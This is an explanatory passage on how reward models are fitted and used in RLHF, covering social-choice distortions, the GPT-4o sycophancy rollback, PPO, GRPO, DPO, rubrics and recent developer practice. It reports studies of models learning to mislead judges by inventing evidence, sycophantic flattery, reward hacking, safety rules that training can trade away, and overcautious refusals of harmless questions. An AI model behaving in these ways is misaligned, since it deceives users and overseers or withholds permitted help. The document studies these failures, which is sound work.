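Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the scores rank answers by their average win rate against the other answers. At the scores that minimise the loss, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference to the loss. This happens only when each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its real one. In the previous section's example, people chose A over B 80% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, which averages 70%. The fit predicted 67% and 73%, which also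 averages 70%. Since a higher score means a higher predicted average, it must also mean a higher real average.

The example of the sixty and the forty can be extended with a third answer, C. C is a clumsier version of B, so everyone prefers B to C. The sixty rank the answers A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
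| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score. The fitted model gives B a 58% chance of beating A, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed and 60% of people still prefer A.

The better answer wins here only by luck. If C had been a clumsier version of A, A's Borda count would have been 80% and B's only 40%. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The scores can then depend on how many paraphrases of each answer are in the sample.

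People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the sixty claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A on top with 60%. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a defence proposed by Kleine Buening and colleagues that uses a median of several fitted rewards and leaves raters much less to gain from lying.

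Even a routine step in preparing the data can change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each pair and discard the percentages. The fit then ranks answers by how many of these votes they win, a method called the *Copeland rule*. A wins both of its votes, so it ranks first again.

The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics say this rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists two further risks: a large group's strong preferences may be diluted, and rare but important preferences may disappear in the average.

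A reward model that can't score each answer independently may do even worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues that, when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the usual ways of fitting it can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers.

### How much average welfare a fit can lose

Disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the fit generally ranks answers by average benefit if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. Distortion arises when some answers are more divisive than others, as A is. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if people always pick the answer they prefer, no method can recover this ranking in every case, even from unlimited comparisons.

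Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large the loss can be. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry curve with steepness β.

On this scale, the sixty might get a utility of 0.1 from A and 0 from B, while the forty get 0 from A and 1 from B. The average utility is then 0.06 for A and 0.4 for B. When β is above about 16, A wins most of the comparisons even though it gives people less than a sixth of the utility they would get from B.

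Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2, which is 8 when β is 16. For large β, RLHF has a distortion of at least about β. An alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, achieves β/2, the best possible. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote, without compressing the comparisons into scores. With only A and B to choose from, though, it would also pick A.

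The difference becomes much larger when training must keep the policy close to the original model, as RLHF normally does. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning's stays at about β/2.

These are worst cases, not measurements of real chatbots. Haghtalab also co-wrote a more favourable follow-up with Oko, Ulichney and others, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. It analyses RLHF with *reward clipping*, which limits how extreme a score can be, and focuses on the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model would give before RLHF.

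### Rewards for more than one kind of judge

One remedy is for the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Pooling the two sets of judgments hides which criterion each rater used.

They then tested the reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it scored the more helpful answer higher when the prompt was harmless.

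| Reward model | Comparisons used | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, used cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, so that an answer some raters would reject got a low score. Predicting the range didn't help by itself. The method can detect that people disagree about A, but the comparisons still don't show whether the forty dislike it by 10 points or by 1.

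Numerical ratings would capture that difference in how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to people's true utilities learns their average. But the same rating would have to mean the same thing from everyone, and it doesn't, which is partly why developers adopted comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving strong feelings more weight could be dangerous, because it caters to the people with the most extreme preferences.

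Other proposals treat groups of people separately. MaxMin-RLHF aims to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. It would pick B, because A leaves the forty 10 points worse off. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving groups influence in proportion to their size. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) asks whether the best possible distortion can hold for many overlapping groups at once without much more data. Someone has to specify the groups in advance, so this approach might not protect the Pell Grant students if nobody thought to ask about income.

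### Comparisons made with limited attention

Even people who want the same thing may not notice which answer provides it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes a comparison with this formula:

log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), as in the previous section, and in the Bradley–Terry model they equal the gap between two scores. The *value* of an answer is how good the rater would judge it to be after careful study, and *attention* is how much of the difference in value affects the choice. The *default* covers influences unrelated to value, such as the order of the answers or a familiar format.

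A nearly even vote can therefore mean that two answers are close in value or that judges mostly missed a large difference between them. If two answers differ in value by 0.2 and attention is 1, the better one gets 55% of the votes. It also gets 55% if they differ by 4 and attention is only 0.05. In the second case, one answer might contain a dangerous mistake that is hard to spot, but the fit treats both pairs the same way. Xing recommends being especially suspicious of near-even votes on safety questions.

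Xing also gives a test for whether any set of scores can fit the comparisons exactly. The log odds around every loop of comparisons must add up to zero. In the previous section's example, they are 1.39 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and −0.41 for C over A. The total is 1.83, so no scores fit exactly.

The log odds around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero because each is a difference between two scores, and the differences cancel. Conversely, if the log odds add up to zero around every loop, we can set one answer's score to 0 and find the others by adding log odds along any route, since all routes give the same result. Without defaults, the loops add up to zero if attention is the same for every pair, because that only rescales the scores, but they generally don't if attention varies between pairs.

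Scores fitted to people's comparisons can rank answers wrongly even if the majority is right about every pair. In one of Xing's examples, A has a value of 2, B of 1 and C of 0. The flaws in C are obvious next to B but harder to see next to A. At one strength of attention, 60% of people correctly choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C. The Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the others, is then 60% for A and 64% for B, so B gets the highest score.

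Scores can pass the test without measuring value. If people like concise answers, the default may act as a fixed bonus for each concise answer. The bonuses cancel around a loop, so the scores fit perfectly even though those for concise answers include the bonus. Suppose a thorough answer has a value of 2 and a concise one has a value of 1.5. If attention is 0.5 and the bonus is 0.6, the thorough answer scores 1 and the less valuable concise answer scores 1.35.

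Different combinations of value, attention and defaults predict exactly the same choices, so collecting more votes can't separate them. Low attention also makes each vote less informative. When attention is half as strong, it takes about four times as many votes to find out which of two answers is better.

Xing looked for loops of comparisons whose log odds don't add up to zero in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. No set of scores could account for about 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. The average was 2.5% in simulations where scores fit apart from chance deviations. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

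But the misfit is small, and counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the evidence. Xing also notes that the votes come from many people and prompts, so disagreement could have caused the same pattern. The result is stronger evidence against a perfect score than it is for limited attention as the cause.

The time people take to answer could help distinguish a near tie from a larger difference that their choices don't reveal. In an older experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices showed which bar was closer but almost nothing about how much closer it was. Comparing bars is much simpler than comparing essays, though, and nobody has shown that measuring response time works for written answers.

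### Answers that convince without being correct

A policy trained on people's approval can raise its reward by being right or seeming right. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a chatbot flatters people or agrees with them to win their approval. A chatbot can also defend a wrong answer so well that people believe it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a similar-sized model wrote computer programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges didn't know whether the model had gone through RLHF.

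For the passage questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes and another on a reward learned from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs that way. The share of correct outputs barely changed after training, but people approved the outputs more often in all three cases.

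| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judges without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The last column covers only the questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the second row, the judges were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

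The trained question-answering models invented evidence or selected only the passages that supported their answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The models were small by current standards, and the judges had little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, so the figures don't show how often a current chatbot misleads someone who can check its answer.

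### The GPT-4o rollback

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

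OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the sycophancy worse.

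Adding user feedback to the main reward signal can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest answer gets 2 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, while the flattering answer gets 1 from the main signal and 2 from users. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user feedback 0.2, the honest answer wins by 1.7 to 1.2. If the weights are 0.5 each, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.25.

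OpenAI didn't claim the thumbs data alone caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong," he wrote in a comment reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*.

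Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial had the same weakness as the reward, since both relied on whether users liked the answers.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities, because one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. Offering a choice would help where users disagree, but some might choose a flattering personality.

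### How far better judging helps

Developers can reply that these problems come from quick, untrained feedback, and that better judges with clear instructions would avoid many of them. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI's closely supervised summary labellers agreed with its researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. But even the researchers disagreed with each other on about 27% of the comparisons.

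Clear instructions can reduce disagreement by making everyone answer the same question. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden context. With one version of their method, the share was 89% for the helpfulness comparisons and 77% for the harmlessness comparisons, but 53% when they pooled the two. Someone still has to decide what the instructions say and what to do when they conflict. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is another choice between people's competing values.

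Judges who are told to value accuracy still have to be able to find the errors. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, judges made mistakes even though the researchers had selected people with relevant experience, given them practice examples and paid them more for correct judgements. The programmers could also run the code. Removing the time limit for the people whose judgements trained the reward model didn't prevent the mistakes either, although the judges who tested the results still had only three minutes.

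In the GPT-4o case, expert testers noticed a problem that didn't show up in the user data. OpenAI's written guidelines, the *Model Spec*, also explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Neither the testers' concerns nor the guidelines stopped the release. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good, but its account includes no measurement of how much these changes helped.

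AI systems can also help people judge. In Xing's terms, such help is useful if it increases attention to the differences that matter. *RLHS* (2025) tries to do this by having a language model simulate what happens after a conversation, so that the judge can take the consequences into account. For example, a customer might be happy to hear that a camera is waterproof, but unhappy when it fails underwater. Models trained on these later judgements served users' interests better than models trained on immediate ones. The simulation must be realistic, because if the simulated camera worked underwater, the judge would reward the false claim.

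Another option is to show judges a critique written by a language model. But the critique can be flawed even when its verdict is correct, as in the previous section's example of the French Revolution. A judge who relies on such a critique may choose the right answer but learn the wrong reason for it.

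## How the score is used to train a language model

A reward model only produces scores. Developers usually use reinforcement learning to improve a language model with those scores. They normally also penalize the language model for departing from its earlier behaviour, partly because the scores can be wrong.

### One prompt through a training step

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" The policy (the language model in training) writes four answers, sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reward model scores them 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

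The training program then compares the policy with a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. For each answer, it divides the answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, takes the logarithm, multiplies it by a constant β and subtracts the result from the score. Developers call the subtracted amount a *KL penalty* because the average of that logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models.

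Small changes in token probabilities add up over a long answer. If the policy makes each of 300 tokens 1% more likely than the reference model does, the whole answer becomes about 20 times as likely (1.01³⁰⁰). The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3. If this is the answer that scored 2, the penalty reduces its reward to 1.7. Suppose the other three answers are as likely as they were under the reference model, so they have no penalty.

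Next, the program subtracts a baseline from each net score. The baseline can be the average of the four scores, 0.925, which gives advantages of +0.775, +0.075, −0.425 and −0.425. The update makes the tokens of the first two answers more likely and those of the other two less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The program then repeats the process with other prompts and the slightly changed policy.

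Developers differ in whether and how they use a KL penalty. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) makes it a separate term in the training objective instead of subtracting it from each score, and the experiments in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used none.

### The objective and its exact solution

With the penalty, training tries to maximise the average, over prompts x and the policy's answers y, of

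r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where r is the score, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β). It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

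To see why, we can use the solution to replace r in the objective. The expression becomes

β log Z(x) − β log( π(y|x) / π\*(y|x) )

Z doesn't depend on the policy. The average of the remaining logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. So π\* is the optimal policy.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. With β at 1, multiplying each probability by e raised to the answer's reward gives 0.6, 0.3e ≈ 0.82 and 0.1e³ ≈ 2.01, which add up to 3.42. C's new probability is therefore 2.01/3.42, or about 0.59.

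| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.60 |
| β = 3 | 0.465 | 0.324 | 0.211 | 0.96 |
| β = 1 | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.587 | 2.00 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 2.99 |

Suppose C is a confident falsehood that deserved a score of −1 but was given a high score by mistake. With the correct score and β at 1, training would have cut C's probability from 10% to under 3%. The mistaken score instead raises it to 59%, and with β at 0.3 the policy gives C almost every time.

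The reward model's arbitrary zero point again has no effect on the solution, because Z cancels it. But the scale of the scores matters, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

Under this formula, a low β turns a majority's preference into nearly the only answer the model gives. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and 80% of people prefer the first, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. With β at 1, the trained policy gives the first answer 80% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. With β at 0.1, it favors the first answer by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If only 60% of people preferred the first answer, the policy would still give it 98% of the time at that β.

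In practice, training stops before the policy reaches the exact solution, so the formula describes the policy that training moves toward. The KL penalty also doesn't reliably keep the policy away from answers with mistaken scores, as the next section explains.

### Where PPO and GRPO get their baseline

In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the baseline comes from a critic like the one in the opening section. This second network, called the value function, estimates an answer's reward from the prompt and the text so far. According to Liu and colleagues, PPO became the dominant method in early large-scale RLHF, but it takes a lot of computation, partly because it trains this extra network.

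*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average score is the baseline. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If one answer in a group of four is correct and earns 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The correct answer has an advantage of +1.5, and each wrong one has −0.5. If three are correct, they get +0.5 each and the wrong answer gets −1.5. So a correct answer counts for more on a prompt that the policy usually fails.

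If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Developers therefore look for tasks that the current policy sometimes solves. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports testing tasks for difficulty before training on them. Its predecessor, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), wrote 16 answers per prompt, which makes it less likely that all the answers get the same score.

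PPO and GRPO also limit how much the policy learns from one batch of answers. If the limit is 20% and a token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy wrote the answer, a positive advantage stops increasing that probability once it reaches 0.36. This limit, called *clipping*, compares the policy with a recent version of itself, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model. So if the KL penalty is weak or absent, the policy can still move far from the reference model in many small steps.

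### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the exact solution in 2023 to train on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Their method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and Z is the same for both. Substituting into that model gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

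P(A over B) = σ( β log( π\*(A)/π_ref(A) ) − β log( π\*(B)/π_ref(B) ) )

DPO replaces π\* with the policy being trained and adjusts that policy to maximize the probability of people's choices. The loss is the same as for a reward model, except that β times a log-ratio of probabilities replaces the score.

That quantity, β log(π/π_ref), is DPO's *implicit reward*. In the example with β at 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C under the best policy are log(0.175/0.6) = −1.23, log(0.238/0.3) = −0.23 and log(0.587/0.1) = 1.77. Adding log Z, which is 1.23, to each recovers the original rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The implicit reward depends on both the trained model and the reference model, so an engineer who has only the trained model can't calculate it.

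At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every comparison has a predicted probability of 50%. Suppose training then doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the other's. With β at 0.1, the gap in implicit reward is 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14, and the prediction rises only to 53%. To predict an 80% preference, DPO has to change the odds between the answers by a factor of about a million, as before.

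DPO is simpler to run because the policy doesn't have to write answers during training. But it learns from a fixed set of answers, so it gets no feedback on the new ones the policy would produce as it changes. Its loss also depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, which can grow while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. DPO still assumes that one score per answer explains people's choices. Liu and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model can do better when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions are wrong, while DPO is most attractive when the policy network can represent people's preferences well.

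When comparisons are unanimous, the gap grows without limit, as it does for a reward model, so the best policy never gives the rejected answer, whatever β is. Liu and colleagues attribute a more general framework to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues (2024), in which the developer chooses how to convert preference percentages into reward. Using the log odds gives the same best policy as PPO and DPO when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Using the percentage itself keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy when comparisons are unanimous.

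### Checkers and rubrics

When a program can check the result, developers often use a *verifiable reward*. The Nemotron 3.5 models were trained on 2,847 programming problems from past Olympiad-level competitions. A program compiled each solution and ran it against tests. It gave a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less, so a solution that failed one test got the same reward as one that didn't compile.

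Mathematical answers can be hard to check because the same answer can take many forms. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual fix, which is to require a fixed format and add a reward for following it. Another option is to have a language model compare the answer with the key. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that, in tests on an internal model, this worked 2.0% better on average than a simple program for science and mathematics tasks. A "verifiable" reward can therefore still depend on a language model's judgement. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers who can check answers must still decide what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much.

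For tasks without an answer key, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language model judges one at a time. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

A rubric for medical advice might give 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for a warning about danger signs and 2 for plain language. An answer with the right diagnosis in plain language but no warning earns 7 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.7. One that has the warning and plain language but the wrong diagnosis scores 0.5, which may be far more than it deserves.

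Rubric scores are easier to inspect than one overall score, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that they are still proxies for what the developer wants. Developers combine them in different ways. The system in *AgentOmnia* (2026) reduces each rubric result to 0 or 1. For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent, a judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the average is multiplied by five to give a score from 5 to 25. A program also checks some predictions and gives each 0 or 25. The developers weight the judge's score and the program's score 9 to 1. If a prediction gets both scores, an average rating of 4 and a failed check give 0.9 × 20 = 18, while a rating of 3 and a passed check give 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 25 = 16, so the prediction that failed the check scores higher.

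### What adding scores together loses

Earlier sections showed that no weighted sum can pick out certain compromises. Training also loses information when it turns the total into an advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined the common practice of adding up several rewards and applying GRPO to the total.

Suppose an answer can earn 1 point for being correct and 1 for following the format, and the policy writes two answers to each prompt. If one answer earns 0 and the other 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If one earns 0 and the other 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better answer is now both correct and well formatted. With two answers, dividing by the standard deviation always removes the size of the gap. If both answers earn 1, both advantages are 0, even if one is correct but badly formatted and the other is well formatted but wrong.

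Liu, Dong and colleagues instead calculate a separate advantage for each reward and then add the advantages. An answer that is better on both rewards gets +1.41, and one that is better on only one gets +0.71. On competition mathematics, with rewards for accuracy and for staying within a length limit, their method raised accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3% for a small DeepSeek model and 2.3% for a Qwen model. Leaving out the division also separates the two cases, but in their tool-calling experiment it didn't improve results, and the model failed to learn the format.

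They also found that weights often fail to set priorities when one aim is much easier than another. GRPO's formula helps explain this. Suppose every answer to a hard problem is wrong, but some are short enough to earn a length bonus. The answers' rewards then differ only by the bonus, so the bonus determines all the advantages. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a bonus with a weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as one with a weight of 1.

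They recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. If only correct answers can earn the length bonus, a group of wrong answers gets no update. NVIDIA did something similar for a model that reasons about video. Correct answers kept their full reward for up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and the reward then fell gradually by at most 5%.

### Safety rules as deductions

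Developers can also build prohibitions into the score. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a reward for agents that use software tools. The reward is normally the share of required criteria met, minus a term for forbidden content. If the agent makes a forbidden change or causes an unrequested side effect, the reward is instead 0.25c − 0.25, where c is the share of criteria met. An attempt to reach the system behind the test environment, or to inject instructions, results in a reward of −0.25.

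An agent that meets every criterion but makes a forbidden change gets 0, while one that follows the rules and meets 70% of the criteria gets 0.7. Despite this large deduction, training can still favour breaking the rule, because it maximises the average score. A plan that meets every criterion but breaks the rule one time in five averages 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the safe plan. Training therefore treats a violation as a deduction to be weighed against other gains, and an undetected violation doesn't lower the score at all.

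A group baseline can weaken the deduction further. Suppose all four runs in a group make the forbidden change and meet 100%, 60%, 60% and 20% of the criteria. Their rewards are 0, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, which average −0.1. The run that met every criterion is above average, so the update makes that run more likely, including its forbidden change.

A developer can avoid this by setting the advantage directly. When training its video model, NVIDIA gave any answer with malformed reasoning tags an advantage of −5. Such an answer becomes less likely even if the whole group made the same mistake.

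Putting too much weight on safety can make a model refuse harmless questions. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused such questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, while another reward model, held out of training, penalized them.

### One number for a long task

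In GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. *A Brief Overview* (2026) describes the resulting *credit assignment* problem, which is that a single reward at the end doesn't show which tokens led to it. An agent in the Nemotron study could take up to 200 turns on a tool-use task and 250 on a software task. If it works correctly for 149 turns and deletes the wrong file on the 150th, the update discourages the first 149 turns as much as the mistake.

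Repetition corrects this on average, because useful actions turn up more often in successful runs than in failed ones, but it can take many runs. If an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, it takes about 200 runs with the action and 200 without to distinguish the effect from luck with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors). If the action raises the chance only to 51%, it takes about 20,000 of each. A long task may depend on many decisions with effects that small, and each run can take hours.

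PPO's value function can help, because its estimate should drop when the agent makes a serious mistake. Later tokens then have a lower baseline, so most of the penalty falls on the mistake. This works only if the value function has learned to predict a lower reward after such a mistake.

Another approach is to score each intermediate step with a *process reward model*, rather than giving the complete solution one score with an *outcome reward model*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that scoring steps gives a richer signal but requires more labelling and computing. DeepSeek tried process rewards early in its work on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, and gave them up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, the developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning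 and to judge whether a step was correct. They also concluded that using a model to score the steps would inevitably lead to reward hacking, and that the model would need retraining. Using steps that a program can check avoids some of these problems, but rewarding steps can bring back the praise loops described in the section on human trainers.

Some developers now get a signal for every token from another model. In *on-policy distillation*, the student model writes an answer, and a teacher model supplies the probability it would have given each token. The advantage of a token is

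log( teacher's probability / student's probability )

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the advantage is +1.39. If the teacher gives it only 0.01, the advantage is −2.30. This is DPO's implicit reward without the β, where the teacher replaces the trained policy and the student replaces the reference model. The teacher usually learned from rewards at the end of its own tasks, so distillation passes on the teacher's solution to the credit assignment problem instead of producing a new one.

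### What developers use now

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have published the most detailed recent accounts of this training. DeepSeek-R1 marked a shift away from learned reward models. Its first version, R1-Zero, was trained with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. The developers avoided neural reward models at that stage because they had found that the model being trained could exploit them in large-scale training.

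Since then, developers have mostly combined several kinds of reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones did better than using either alone. *GLM-5* (2026) describes combining rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models, and using answers by human experts as examples of style. The developers of Step 3.5 Flash use checkers where they can. For other tasks, a generative reward model trained on preference data compares each answer with a fixed answer, and a rubric judge grades research reports.

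DeepSeek's current approach goes furthest in replacing human comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the developers no longer use conventional reward models that output a score. They use rules and tests for tasks that are easy to check, and a generative reward model with rubrics for the rest. The policy network itself serves as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring highly robust and needs only a "minimal" set of human annotations. But a network that judges its own answers may miss the errors it made in them.

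NVIDIA still collects human preferences. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main stage of reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, the next focused on software engineering, and the last was RLHF. For its RLHF stage, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the preference dataset HelpSteer3, some of Chatbot Arena's public votes, and synthetic safety data. A generative reward model then compared every pair of answers to a prompt, which would take 120 comparisons for 16 answers.

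The October 2026 report on Nemotron 3.5 Super gives the clearest figures. NVIDIA first trained one model on verifiable rewards and RLHF together, then trained copies of it as specialists. It trained the alignment specialist mainly with RLHF, using newly collected preference data. A generative reward model compared this specialist's answers with those of a fixed model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, and the reward was the average of separate rubric scores. NVIDIA then distilled the specialists into one student. The table shows how NVIDIA divided the prompts among the specialists.

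| Teacher | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 35% | – |
| Reasoning | 25% | – |
| Alignment (mainly RLHF) | 20% | 30% |
| Using tools on images | 15% | 20% |
| Reasoning about images | – | 20% |
| Reasoning about video and tracking objects | – | 20% |
| Frozen copy of the student | 5% | 10% |

The first stage had 30 steps of 512 prompts and the second had 40 steps of 1,024, so the alignment teacher handled about 27% of all the prompts. This is the best available estimate of how much of this training still depends on human preferences, but it only counts prompts in one phase and doesn't measure computing time or influence on the final model. It also excludes the RLHF in the earlier joint stage, and the alignment teacher was trained partly with a separate method that taught it when not to answer.

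The name of a training stage does not reliably show where its reward comes from. The "verifiable reward" stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, included chat and safety as well as mathematics and code. Even where no person compares the policy's own answers, human judgement affects the reward through expert answers and the preference data used to train generative judges. The balance of reward sources may differ for the largest closed models. OpenAI, for example, gave no weights for its reward signals in its account of the GPT-4o rollback.

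## Why optimising an imperfect reward goes wrong

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The developers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the reward was the game's score, which also went up when the boat hit certain targets. The agent learned to loop through three of these targets for points instead of finishing.

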